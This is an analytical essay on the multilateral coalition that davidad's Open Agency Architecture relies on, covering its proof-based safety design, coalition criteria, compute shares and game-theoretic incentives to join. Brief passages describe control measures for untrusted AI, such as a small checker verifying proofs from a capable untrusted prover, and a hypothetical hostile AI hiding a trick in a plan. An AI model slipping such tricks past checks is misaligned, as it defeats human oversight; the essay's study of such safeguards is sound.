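# The multilateral coalition assumed by the Open Agency Architecture

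## What the Open Agency Architecture is and where it needs a coalition

The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) is a plan for building a very capable AI system that people could prove safe before switching it on, and whose aims many governments, companies and other parties would have agreed on beforehand. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes under the name davidad, published it on the forum LessWrong in December 2022 as *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The post is mostly about the technical work of modelling and proofs. It mentions a coalition twice but hardly describes it, though the plan relies on that coalition to pay for the system, settle what it is for, decide whether to deploy it and keep everyone else from deploying something worse in the meantime.

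### The question and the proposed answer

davidad starts by asking how to build an AI system that "helps us ethically end the acute risk period" without adding catastrophic risks that would leave the world worse off than it already is. The acute risk period is the time during which someone could cause a global catastrophe by building unsafe AI. A course of action that brings this period to an end, and that many parties have agreed to, is a pivotal process. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), an explanation that davidad proofread, mention "nanobots everywhere" and a very persuasive chatbot as candidates. They offer these only in passing, but the scale is about right: in a footnote, davidad allows for a period after deployment in which the system builds "planetary-scale infrastructure".

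The goal is more modest than the means. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), davidad proposes to specify only the absence of a catastrophe and perhaps a handful of limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. That would allow more time for the harder problem of building AI that fully shares human values. He accepts that this is a compromise and cites short timelines and slow theoretical progress as his reasons.

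davidad answers the opening question by separating four things that a single trained agent does together: modelling the world, stating what people want, planning, and acting. As evidence that the split need not reduce performance, he points to MuZero, a game-playing system that plans by searching ahead in a model it has learned, and which he thought could probably still beat the language model GPT-4 at Go. The example is limited evidence because Go has fixed rules and an undisputed score, and because people cannot read MuZero's internal model.

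The OAA's world-model is a formal, human-readable description of how the relevant parts of the world behave, at scales from quantum chemistry upwards. Language models would draft it from existing science, and human experts would check it line by line. Because scientific theories compete and some uncertainties can't sensibly be given a probability, the world-model is a large family of models, and any guarantee about a plan has to hold even in the model where the plan does worst. A reader commenting on davidad's post summarised the hope that if a hostile AI hides a trick in a plan, at least one model in the family should reveal it, and the plan will be rejected. The family also has to be narrow enough for some useful plan to pass, which the same reader thought was much of the difficulty.

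A specification is a formal statement, in the world-model's terms, of what the system must achieve or must not let happen. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives the example of a ceiling on the probability that an AI controller harms somebody who would have stayed unharmed had the AI done nothing. Most specifications would be such prohibitions. davidad hopes to write many of them as rules against crossing the boundary between a thing and its surroundings, defined mathematically as a Markov blanket. He says in Kolly and Segerie that the OAA could keep people from dying of violence or pandemics but probably not of cancer, because cancer happens inside the boundary.

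A policy is a neural network that takes in what the system has seen and done so far and outputs probabilities for its next action. Developers train it inside the world-model. Before deployment, an AI system has to find a certificate, which is a proof that the policy meets a specification within a stated probability, in a form that a simple program can check. The AI that searches for the proof can be highly capable and untrustworthy, because its ability affects only how long the search takes. The checker determines whether the proof is valid, and it is small enough for people to verify by hand. Ordinary safety testing covers only the cases that testers thought to try, whereas the proof covers every case in the world-model. If the AI finds no certificate, the policy is not deployed. If it finds one and the parties approve, the policy is deployed to act at a high level of abstraction, and it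 assigns detailed jobs to narrow agents with short time limits.

These methods establish that a policy meets a specification, but not whether the specification is good or whom it benefits. Kolly and Segerie criticize the plan for, among other things, substituting a political bargain for outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI a goal that captures what people want. Dalrymple also recognizes that a recipe for AI that certifiably follows arbitrary specifications will work for specifications that the people affected had no part in writing. A single government with the same tools could produce equally valid proofs. The coalition is therefore part of the case for the plan's safety, as well as its source of funding.

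### Four hypotheses, two of them about a coalition

davidad rests the plan on four hypotheses:

- **Scientific Sufficiency:** people can build a world-model accurate enough to end the acute risk period and still understand it as well as they understand existing science.
- **Deontic Sufficiency:** there is a set of conditions that people can understand, that a system can feasibly satisfy, and that together make existential safety highly probable.
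- **Model-Checking Feasibility:** proving things about trained policies could become practical soon enough that switching to this method would be a strong Pareto improvement for an "implementation-adequate coalition".
- **Time-Bounded Optimization:** training can produce capable policies that work to a time limit and avoid locking the world into one course, with the "founding coalition" perhaps choosing the limit.

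A strong Pareto improvement is a change that makes every party in the group better off, and an implementation-adequate coalition is, roughly, a group with enough of the important actors to carry out the plan. For the third hypothesis to hold, the proofs must be possible, they must arrive in time, and the right group of decision-makers must gain by waiting for them. The hypothesis could fail even without a mathematical obstacle, for example if the method came two years late or if one indispensable company expected to do better alone.

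The technical part is itself uncertain. Kolly and Segerie report fast progress in verifying neural networks, with the best methods handling about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022, but they note that checking agents trained by trial and error still worked only in simple environments. In a comment on their post, a sceptical reviewer of the agenda doubted that anyone could use it to run a provably safe robot factory, which the reviewer considered a minimum for useful AI. The reviewer also questioned whether paying for the method would be politically feasible, even if everything else worked.

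davidad argues that any false hypothesis will be discovered before deployment, so that the attempt ends as "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This seems right for the technical claims, or at least it is what the design aims at. It is less reassuring about the coalition, because if the coalition fails, its former members and everybody outside it go on building AI, whereas a policy whose proof fails is simply not deployed. Kolly and Segerie argue that the plan can only start late, since it needs AI systems close to human-level generality just to write the world-model, and that it could fail quickly if such generality comes sooner than expected or the major companies cannot agree. The OAA would not have caused a catastrophe that followed such a failure, but it would not have prevented it either.

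### Why it is an agency

The name plays on two senses of "agency". According to Kolly and Segerie, davidad chose it because the plan needs many people to work together, stays open to inspection, and functions more like an international organisation than a single agent. He took the name and many of the broad ideas from the researcher Eric Drexler.

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) contrasts two models of advanced AI. In the familiar one, a unitary agent has its own goals, forms plans that others may be unable to read, and acts on them. People may get only one chance to set those goals correctly. In an open agency, people supply the goals as prompts. Various generative models propose plans, other systems compare and criticise them, and task-oriented agents carry out the chosen plan in increments, under a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors watch the results and provide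 feedback for the next revision. Drexler stresses that he is describing "roles and relationships, not the systems" in them. A very powerful model could fill any of the roles, since the safety comes from how the roles constrain one another.

davidad kept the separate roles, the bounded tasks and the legible plans. He also relied on Drexler's argument that large ensembles of AI systems can be set up so that they are very unlikely to collude. (That argument was already in circulation. By the dates on LessWrong's topic page, *Open Agency Architecture*, Drexler posted his model two months after davidad's plan.) The formal world-model, the certificates and the bargaining among stakeholders are additions, and they change what the arrangement demands of politics. Drexler's pattern suits a company building a factory, and he offers travel planning as an everyday instance. Nobody needs a treaty for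 that. He does say that protecting the world from dangerous agents "may require a degree of human coordination that is difficult to achieve", and he takes the matter no further. The OAA has to take it further, because it ends with one top-level policy acting at planetary scale, and somebody has to be entitled to set that policy's aims.

### The coalition's four jobs

The coalition's first job is to fund the work. davidad thought the world-model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, though the sceptical reviewer found this very implausible. Kolly and Segerie expect that the major AI companies would also have to agree to stop developing ever larger models for at least a year, and possibly longer if the simulation needs a lot of computing.

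Next, the coalition must agree on its aims. According to the 2023 list, governments need not merge into one world government, but the objectives of a pivotal process will require international negotiation and agreement. The parties must also settle the prohibitions. Because they may disagree about how the world works as well as about what they want, davidad provides for records of who has reviewed which part of the model, who defers to whom, and where they have agreed to disagree.

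A policy needs a certificate and then stakeholders' approval before it can be deployed. In davidad's outline, stakeholders receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it. They then decide whether the policy is ready, either by a weighted majority vote or by another procedure that a weighted majority prefers.

The last job is to restrain outsiders. Problem 11 on the 2023 list is that someone else deploys unsafe superintelligence first, "possibly by stealing it from you". The two-line solution is to set effectively global compute thresholds, meaning limits on the number of operations used to train an AI system, and to build the infrastructure to monitor them. Elsewhere on the list, davidad suggests this could work because dangerous capabilities seem, "for now", to depend on large amounts of computing hardware, which governments could control as they control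 other very dangerous materials.

The word "coalition" covers investors, negotiators, voters and enforcers, and the plan does not specify how much these groups overlap. One body may not be able to fill all four roles. Companies can help fund the research but cannot police other countries' data centres, and the people with the most at stake in the aims may have neither money nor hardware.

### How much of this is written down

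The OAA rests on only five documents: davidad's post of December 2022, Drexler's essay, Kolly and Segerie's explanation of April 2023, davidad's problem list of August 2023, and the 2024 programme thesis he wrote for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. The most direct discussion of governance is in an annex to Kolly and Segerie's explanation, and davidad wrote much of that annex. In the main text, Kolly and Segerie leave open who the stakeholders would be, how they would be represented, how much weight each would carry, and how to measure what each stands to gain or lose.

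The documents mostly assume the coalition rather than design it. In an appendix to the thesis, for example, Dalrymple models two players who each choose between a safe design and mainstream AI. He sets the value of coming second to a rival with a safe design at no less than 99 per cent of the value of coming first, because a safe design "would be multilateralist" by his definition. That figure holds only if the coalition shares the benefits with the losers, which the model assumes it does.

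The plan has also changed since 2022. In March 2024 davidad added a note to his original post calling it "largely outdated" by the ARIA thesis. He wrote that he had stopped using OAA as a proper name but still considered its successor, Safeguarded AI, an open agency architecture in the general sense. The thesis keeps the world-models, specifications and certificates, and applies them first to narrow uses such as balancing an electricity grid. It also keeps the hope of international agreement. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann, who succeeded davidad as programme director, judges such agreement "less likely" to come in time.

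## Who has to be in the coalition

davidad set out what he means by a coalition in *AI Neorealism*, a post of December 2022 that preceded the OAA and gave the standard he wanted it to meet. A good AI strategy, by that standard, is a strong Pareto improvement over the default for an implementation-adequate coalition of the decision-makers who matter strategically. Each of them judges by its actual preferences, as it would apply them if it were well informed. In brackets davidad adds that an adequate coalition is approximately a weighted majority. He names no members and does not explain what the weights measure.

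### What the criterion requires

The default here is a strategy profile, the game theory term for a list of what every player does. Members therefore compare the plan with the race they expect if nobody cooperates, rather than with their position today. A government that is comfortable now could still gain from a plan that leaves it slightly poorer if it thinks the race may well end in disaster.

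Only the coalition's members have to gain from the plan, so it does not need unanimous support. The strategy can pass the test even if it leaves others worse off, such as a company that loses its market or a country that has no AI industry but whose citizens are affected by the result. The members do not need to be altruists either, because the plan has to suit their "actual preferences", which include a company's wish for profit and a ruling party's wish to stay in power.

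davidad also drops a common demand on safety methods, which is that they should be about as cheap and capable as the unsafe alternative. The usual reason for that demand is that companies which pay extra for safety lose customers to companies which don't. Under davidad's criterion a slow and expensive system passes if the members still prefer it to the race. He is optimistic that negotiators could agree on such a strategy once somebody has worked one out, and he thinks any strategy that fails the test would need unrealistic victories in governance.

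### An example with five actors

Suppose five actors, A to E, hold all of the world's capacity to build advanced AI, and each actor's weight is its percentage share of that capacity. The payoffs below are invented and give the value each actor expects, on a scale where a catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone.

| Actor | Weight | Default race | Plan completed | Plan attempted while A races on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
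| A | 35 | 40 | 38 | (not a member) |
| B | 25 | 25 | 45 | 18 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 40 | 16 |
| D | 12 | 15 | 35 | 14 |
| E | 8 | 10 | 30 | 12 |

A expects to do well in the race and would lose 2 points under the plan, so it stays out. The other four would each gain 20, so the completed plan is a strong Pareto improvement for them. Together they hold 65 per cent of the weight, a comfortable majority.

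But A keeps building while the others work on world-models and proofs. If this gives A a 60 per cent chance of finishing a dangerous system first, and such a system leaves everybody with nothing, each member's expected payoff falls to 40 per cent of the completed plan's value. B, C and D would then do better in the race than in the coalition, and only E would still gain from joining. B has reason to leave once A's chance of finishing first exceeds about 44 per cent, and without B the remaining three hold only 40 per cent of the weight.

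A smaller majority could do better. If B gave up 5 points to bring A in, A would get 43 and B 40, and both would prefer the plan to the race. Together they hold 60 per cent, which is enough if C, D and E are years behind and cannot catch up before the plan is complete.

The original group of four could also succeed if E were the only maker of the chips A needs, because E could stop selling to A. If E were instead a developer that publishes its models for anyone to download, even a coalition of the other four, with 92 per cent, might fail. Whether a coalition is adequate depends on what the actors outside it can do, which its members' combined weight doesn't measure.

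### Problems with the definition

One way to set the weights comes from *Memos for Minimal Coalitions*, a forum post about how to win agreement to a coordinated pause in AI. A minimal coalition is a set of people whose agreement is enough to make the pause hold, and all of whom are needed. For a six-month pause, the post suggests two such coalitions: the US President and the General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, or the chief executives of the laboratories within six months of the frontier. It proposes ranking such people by their Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages how much each player adds on joining, across every possible order in which the players could join.

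The five actors can join in 120 orders. If any group with more than half the weight is adequate, A's arrival completes an adequate group in 48 of those orders, B's and C's in 28 each, and D's and E's in 8 each. A's Shapley value is 40 per cent, close to its weight of 35. If a group also needs A, because A would wreck any plan made without it, A's arrival completes an adequate group in 84 orders, or 70 per cent, even though A has no more hardware or staff than in the first case.

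This makes the weights more meaningful, but anyone who calculates them must already know which groups are adequate, so the weights can't be used to find that out. The wording davidad uses also risks circularity, since "implementation-adequate" only means "enough to implement the plan". It still leaves two factual questions that people could answer wrongly: which groups could carry out the plan against everybody else, and whether every member of at least one such group would gain. The "weighted majority" is a rough proxy for the answer to the first question, and the example suggests it is a poor one.

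The argument may depend more on the phrase "if well informed" than on the weights. Suppose A values the race at 40 because it sees a 50 per cent chance of an outcome worth 80. If better evidence lowered that chance to 45 per cent, the race would be worth 36 to A, and A would gain by joining the original plan, which is worth 38 to it. Whether the largest actor is a willing member or the main threat therefore depends on a difference of five percentage points in a probability that nobody can measure.

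davidad acknowledges this dependence in the annex to Kolly and Segerie. His case for joining relies on decision-makers believing that even the winner of the race faces a real chance of catastrophe. He calls himself "more optimistic than some" that many of them already believe it and that others will come round. But governments and companies sign agreements on the basis of what they believe at the time. A strategy could pass the test because a suitable coalition would want it if well informed, and still attract no members.

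*Coercive Cooperation*, an essay on how rivals might reach stable outcomes during an AI-driven transition, suggests that a party that sees how both sides could be secure might pressure one that doesn't towards a result that serves both. The pressure could include ordinary diplomatic leverage, and some analysts on the other side might welcome it. This seems possible, but the first party has to be right about the other's interests, and the other has good reason to doubt a rival who claims to know them.

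### The relevant actors in late 2026

The companies that build the most capable models are mostly American, but several of them own little hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the computing power they use.

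The use of AI compute is less concentrated than its ownership. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of operating capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A coalition of developers would therefore leave much of the hardware outside its control. If the coalition included the hardware's owners, it could deny computing power to a developer that refused to join.

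These shares also change quickly. At the end of 2025, Anthropic probably had computing power equivalent to little more than a million Nvidia H100 chips. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent it the whole Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. Weights based on hardware could be badly out of date before the parties finish negotiating.

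Chinese companies have a small share of the hardware, though estimates vary with the method. Customs and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggest that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Epoch AI's ownership figures put Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, but they leave out computing rented abroad and smuggled chips, which may make up about a third of China's total. Domestic production won't close the gap soon, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

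The gap in capability is much smaller. Chinese developers such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot make many of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag of such models behind the best closed models at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. For cyber capabilities, its October 2026 estimate was six to seven months.

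Other tests give somewhat different figures. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months in cyber in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, still judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" in cyber than the strongest closed American models. That is compatible with a lag of a few months, because the leading models improve quickly.

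For the OAA, the length of the lag matters more than the share of chips. If only the American companies observed the year-long pause that Kolly and Segerie thought necessary, and the Chinese companies kept up their pace, the Chinese companies would be ahead within the year by nearly all of these estimates. They might slow down, because following is easier than leading and they have less hardware. Still, a coalition without them resembles the coalition of four that left out A, even though their share of the hardware is closer to E's. Open weights are a further difficulty because, as AISI points out, a developer cannot recall them and users can remove the safeguards. A developer that joins the coalition after releasing a model's weights can't bring in everyone who has a copy.

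The US and Chinese governments matter because each can bind the companies in its territory, including unwilling ones. The US also influences who gets chips in other countries. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, argues that chip production now limits how fast anyone can add computing power, and that the shortage gives the US more leverage.

Some indispensable actors build no frontier models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Nvidia's chips account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Weighting actors by the computing power they own would give TSMC almost no weight, although few developers could expand without it. Taiwan's government belongs in the coalition for the same reason.

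The coalition also has to include the states where the chips end up. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but the Federal Reserve (2026) notes large planned expansions in Asia and the Middle East. Countries along the supply route can matter too. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a discrepancy that Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling.

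### Could middle powers form an adequate coalition?

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership that needs neither the United States nor China. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosts the memo, and Segerie, who helped to explain davidad's plan in 2023, co-wrote it. The partnership's intended members are "AI bridge powers", countries with substantial talent, data and computing capacity but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues argue that these countries can currently either depend on American or Chinese systems, whose suppliers may cut them off, or use less AI and fall behind.

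The partnership would pool members' resources in a few shared facilities, with CERN and Airbus as precedents. Abecassis and colleagues expect the hardware cost of a leading developer's computing cluster to rise from about $3 billion in 2025 to over $20 billion in 2028, which supports their view that no bridge power could keep up alone. They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. That figure somewhat overstates the talent available to the bridge powers, since it includes people who left for American companies and would have to be persuaded to return.

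Hardware is the weaker part of the case. The memo gives the United States about 75 per cent of AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. These figures are rough, because the totals it shows add up to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, less than a tenth of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI reports worldwide. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. If those chips were H100s, half a million of them would be less than a third of what OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025, although newer chips would narrow the gap.

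Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership "need not dominate the frontier to exert meaningful influence". It could give members reliable access to good models, make them less vulnerable to pressure and strengthen their position in negotiations over international rules. If so, the partnership may well be a strong Pareto improvement for its members, and it does well on that part of davidad's criterion.

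The bridge powers' partnership does not look implementation-adequate by itself. Every developer now at the frontier would be outside it and could still finish a dangerous system first. The partnership would also need American chips, according to the paper's own notes, so the United States could slow it more easily than it could slow any non-member. Taiwan's membership would change this in principle, by giving the group far more leverage over chip production than its share of computing power suggests, but that leverage would be harder to use against the United States. The bridge powers could still be useful members of a larger coalition, and could contribute more to it if they had a working model of their own. Until the United States and China join, however, the partnership would add another developer to the race without being able to stop the others.

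## Why a state or company would join

The United States, China and the leading companies would each have to give up a race they might win. In the first programme thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple used a small game-theoretic model to work out when that would be in their interest. In the model, two rivals can both do best by committing to the safe route if it doesn't take too long, it earns some money along the way, and they believe the race is very dangerous. That belief matters most, and it has weakened since the thesis was written.

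### Stag Hunt, Prisoner's Dilemma and Deadlock

Suppose two states, A and B, must each choose between committing to the plan and racing. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B commits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A commits | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B commits, A gets 4 by committing and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets nothing by committing and 2 by racing. The same is true for B, so each side does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Both committing and both racing are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Two states that are already racing may therefore keep racing, even though each would do better if both committed.

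Committing is better for A only if the probability p that B commits is above 2/3. Committing gives A an average of 4p, while racing gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. Other payoffs can change the threshold. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the game with payoffs that give a threshold of 1/2.

If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 4. The states need penalties or rewards that change the payoffs, because even a state that is certain its rival will keep its commitment gains by breaking its own. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives nuclear weapons as a possible case. They cost 1 to build, and a state that gets them first can take 2 from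 its rival, so both states build them and both end up 1 worse off. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* applies the same game to AI.

Lowering the payoff for joint commitment in the original table from 4 to 1 produces Deadlock. Each state again does better by racing whatever the other does, but both now also prefer a race, with a payoff of 2 each, to joint commitment. Better monitoring or enforcement would not help them, because there is no agreement they want to keep.

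### The model in the programme thesis

Dalrymple's model has two identical players, which could be states or companies. A player can commit to a safe design, which means using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the acute risk period is over. Otherwise it builds mainstream AI without that restriction. One player wins the race, and the winner's system either works as intended or causes an accident. An accident is worth 0 to both players, and winning with a mainstream system that works is worth 1.

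The other numbers are assumptions. A mainstream system causes an accident half the time, and a safe design does so 0.6 per cent of the time. A player who loses to a working mainstream system keeps 10 per cent of what the winner gets. If both players make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a player who chooses safety when the other does not wins only 5 per cent of the time.

Safety costs the players time. For T years, safe systems earn only a share α₀ of the profit that unconstrained AI would have earned. After that, the acute risk period is over and the players earn all of it. The fraction of the total value that they keep is

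α = α₀(1 − γ^T) + γ^T

where γ is the annual discount factor, which makes a pound next year worth slightly less than a pound today. Dalrymple sets γ at 1/1.0533, using the US federal funds rate of 5.33 per cent at the time.

With T at 10 years and α₀ at 16.9 per cent, γ^T is about 0.59 and α comes to 0.66. The players give up five-sixths of the profit for a decade but only a third of the total, because more than half of the discounted value comes after year ten. Their expected payoffs are:

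- **Both commit:** 0.66 each. Accidents are rare, and coming second costs almost nothing.
- **Both race:** 0.28 each. The average prize is 0.55, and half the time an accident destroys it.
- **One races alone:** 0.51 for the racer, who nearly always wins but with a system that fails half the time, and 0.08 for the other.

This is a Stag Hunt. With these payoffs, a player does better by cooperating only if it is more than about 57 per cent sure that the other will cooperate too, though Dalrymple does not calculate this threshold.

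### How long the route takes and what it earns

Dalrymple targeted a route that would take less than 15 years and earn more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's value in the meantime. He argued that committing to such a route could become a new equilibrium if scientists around the world came to agree that it existed. His main figure plots the two variables and marks three points: perception at the time, perception after a successful programme, and reality after a successful programme. The table adds the outer edge of his targets. The confidence levels, and every α except the 66 per cent, are calculated from his formulas.

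| | Years (T) | Share earned meanwhile (α₀) | Value kept (α) | Game | Confidence needed in the other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% | Deadlock | No level is enough |
| Perception after success | 13 | 6% | 54% | Stag Hunt | 87% |
| Reality after success | 10 | 16.9% | 66% | Stag Hunt | 57% |
| Edge of the targets | 15 | 5% | 49% | Prisoner's Dilemma | No level is enough |

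The accessible edition of Dalrymple's thesis describes the figure in words, but the ranges it gives do not fit these points. It places the Stag Hunt at 14 years or less and 50 per cent or more, which would exclude both of the points it puts there. (It also gives the 16.9 per cent as 20.) The formulas suggest that these ranges are roughly where the curved boundary meets each axis, and that a route doesn't have to satisfy both. A Stag Hunt requires α to be above about 0.51. A route of 13 years or less meets that requirement even if it earns nothing on the way, and so does a route that earns more than 51 per cent, however long it takes.

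The targets are slightly too loose, since a route that only just meets them is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. At 5 per cent, the limit is about 14 years. The inputs are so rough that a difference of one year hardly matters, and the confidence levels seem more important. If the programme succeeded and moved opinion to 13 years and 6 per cent, each player would still have to be 87 per cent sure that the other would cooperate, which is a lot to ask of rivals without some way to check on each other.

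More players make this harder. Suppose there are five players who decide independently, and any one of them can ruin the plan by racing. To be 87 per cent sure that the other four will all commit, a player has to be about 96 per cent sure of each.

### Assumptions that carry the result

The incentive to join depends partly on the discount rate. At 10 per cent a year, which impatient investors might well demand, even the ten-year route becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. At 1 per cent, a rate that Dalrymple also considers, players could wait more than 70 years while earning only 5 per cent. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, he noted that governments are starting to use lower rates for climate change, and said that the same shift would let players hold off on superintelligence for much longer than the roughly 12 years he had in mind.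 If so, states may be easier to persuade than companies, provided they take the longer view.

The model also assumes that benefits are shared, so that a player who comes second to a safe design loses almost nothing. If second place were worth less than about half of first place, the ten-year route would be a Prisoner's Dilemma. For the 13-year route, the threshold is 86 per cent. A coalition would therefore have trouble staying together if its members doubted that they would get their share, even if they all trusted the technology.

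Dalrymple describes the 50 per cent chance of an accident as "minimally confident". He thinks a person with no firm view either way should assume this figure, and he doesn't derive it from evidence about AI. The ten-year route stays a Stag Hunt only while the players put the risk above about 34 per cent, and the 13-year route only while they put it above 47 per cent. If the players discount the future at 1 per cent, the threshold for the ten-year route is only about 9 per cent.

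The model probably understates the case for the plan, because it assumes the same accident risk whether one player races or both do, and competition probably makes developers less careful. *The Three Filters*, an essay by Amadori, an employee of the advocacy group ControlAI, argues that every competitor will keep cutting corners a little further, since each extra cut looks worthwhile on its own. He expects this to stop only when the least careful competitor is too frightened to continue. If a race between two players raised the risk to 80 per cent, each would need to be only about 17 per cent sure that the other would commit to the ten-year route before committing itself.

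### Reasons other than profit

davidad gives further reasons in the annex to Kolly and Segerie. The main one is a share in governing the result. Stakeholders would put in their own goals, and even their own models of the world, and a bargaining procedure would then choose among the possible policies. This should appeal most to a government that expects to come second, because losing the race would leave it with little say over anything.

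He also thinks that the plan gives people something to aim for, whereas most proposals offer only a danger to avoid. Kolly and Segerie agree that it would be easier to promote than a slowdown. It might also attract a wider range of supporters, since it deals with deliberate misuse as well as accidents. Governments could defend limits on AI research on grounds of fairness and public benefit as well as safety. davidad says this requires specifying who gets substantial bargaining power, for example citizens' assemblies or elected representatives, since the appeal to fairness has little substance otherwise.

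He expects different parts of the system to draw on different laboratories' strengths, which would make it natural for many companies to take part, as many countries did in the International Space Station. A plan to perfect a single model would favour whichever company owned it.

On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, davidad made a more commercial case. Most leading companies have published safety frameworks. As he reads them, the companies don't know what precautions would be enough at certain dangerous capability levels, and say they would stop there. Safeguarded AI would let them keep earning money by holding the dangerous system in a secure container and using it only to design special-purpose systems that they could verify. Any income would be an improvement on stopping. The argument applies only to a company that would actually stop, and davidad accepts that people may be sceptical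 about that. The company would also have to replace a single product on the web with many specialised ones, and it could not sell general-purpose remote workers.

Another reason to join follows from Amadori's essay, though he doesn't use it to support davidad's plan. He thinks a company that got close to superintelligence would lose it, because its own government would take over the project or a foreign one would steal it. A chief executive who believed this would value racing much less than the model assumes, and might prefer a guaranteed place in a coalition. Governments could draw the opposite conclusion, since they would be the ones taking over or stealing the project.

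The governance argument still depends on the belief that even the winner of the race might face a catastrophe. The model supports davidad's view on this, because without accident risk no value of T or α₀ produces a Stag Hunt. But he asks only for a "nontrivial" risk, while in the model, at ordinary interest rates, the players have to put the risk much higher, at somewhere between a third and a half. Many people who take AI risk seriously would give a lower number.

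### Is it a 95 per cent tax?

The forum post *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture* welcomed the thesis when it came out and presented the plan as a way to change the incentives behind the race. A commenter there was less convinced, arguing that if safe systems earn only 5 per cent of what unconstrained AI would earn, they carry a "95% safety tax" that few people will volunteer to pay. The plan would probably need worldwide enforcement to stop bad actors from loosening the constraints.

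Other readers replied that davidad has a governance plan as well as a safety plan, and that the 5 per cent seems to apply only until the acute risk period ends. They are right about the timing. In the model, the players lose 46 per cent of the total value on the 13-year route and 34 per cent on the ten-year route, which are still enormous losses but far less than 95 per cent.

The governance plan is a weaker reply, because a plan for collecting a tax doesn't make anyone more willing to pay it. In a Stag Hunt, each member prefers to commit if the others do, so members may need only some assurance that the others will. But the commenter is probably right that only enforcement would stop an actor that prefers to race whatever the others do. The model can't include such an actor, because its two players are identical.

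davidad's own defence is that the early income makes the delay bearable. Nobody would completely give up an option that might bring 10 per cent economic growth a year, he said on the podcast, but waiting becomes viable if special-purpose systems can cover 15 per cent of the economy. In his model the income counts for less than this suggests. A ten-year route that earned nothing at all would keep 59 per cent of the value and remain a Stag Hunt. If 15 per cent of the economy meant 15 per cent of the profit, the longest acceptable wait would rise from about 13 years to about 17. That is useful, but the length of the route does most of the work. Income may matter more in practice than in the model, since a company that earns nothing for ten years will probably not survive to enjoy the eleventh.

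### What has changed by 2026

AI has become a far larger business since Dalrymple wrote the thesis, as the growth in chip sales shows. In the model, the effect of this growth on players' choices depends on whether the earnings of safe systems keep up with those of unconstrained ones. If every payoff were ten times as big, each player's best choice would stay the same.

α₀ has probably fallen, though this is an inference from scattered figures. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, davidad estimated that 5 to 12 per cent of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify tightly enough to have a single correct answer. He had earlier mentioned 15 per cent, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. He had also hoped for about a billion pounds a year from each early application. After the programme changed course, ARIA's *Safeguarded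 AI Programme Thesis v2* refers to hundreds of millions of pounds a year in areas such as grid balancing and clinical trial design. Meanwhile, the general-purpose products that the plan would restrict have grown quickly.

The research needed would probably also take fewer years now, which helps the plan. In days or weeks, AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs that would have taken people years. They have also become much better at programming. ARIA cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

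But proof is only part of the job. davidad said in the interview that the research on world-models was on schedule to produce useful tools by the end of 2027, but was so far all theory. He thinks that checking a formal account of the relevant science could occupy thousands or even hundreds of thousands of human scientists, with AI assistance. Faster proofs barely speed up that checking, so T has probably fallen by much less than the time needed to prove a theorem has.

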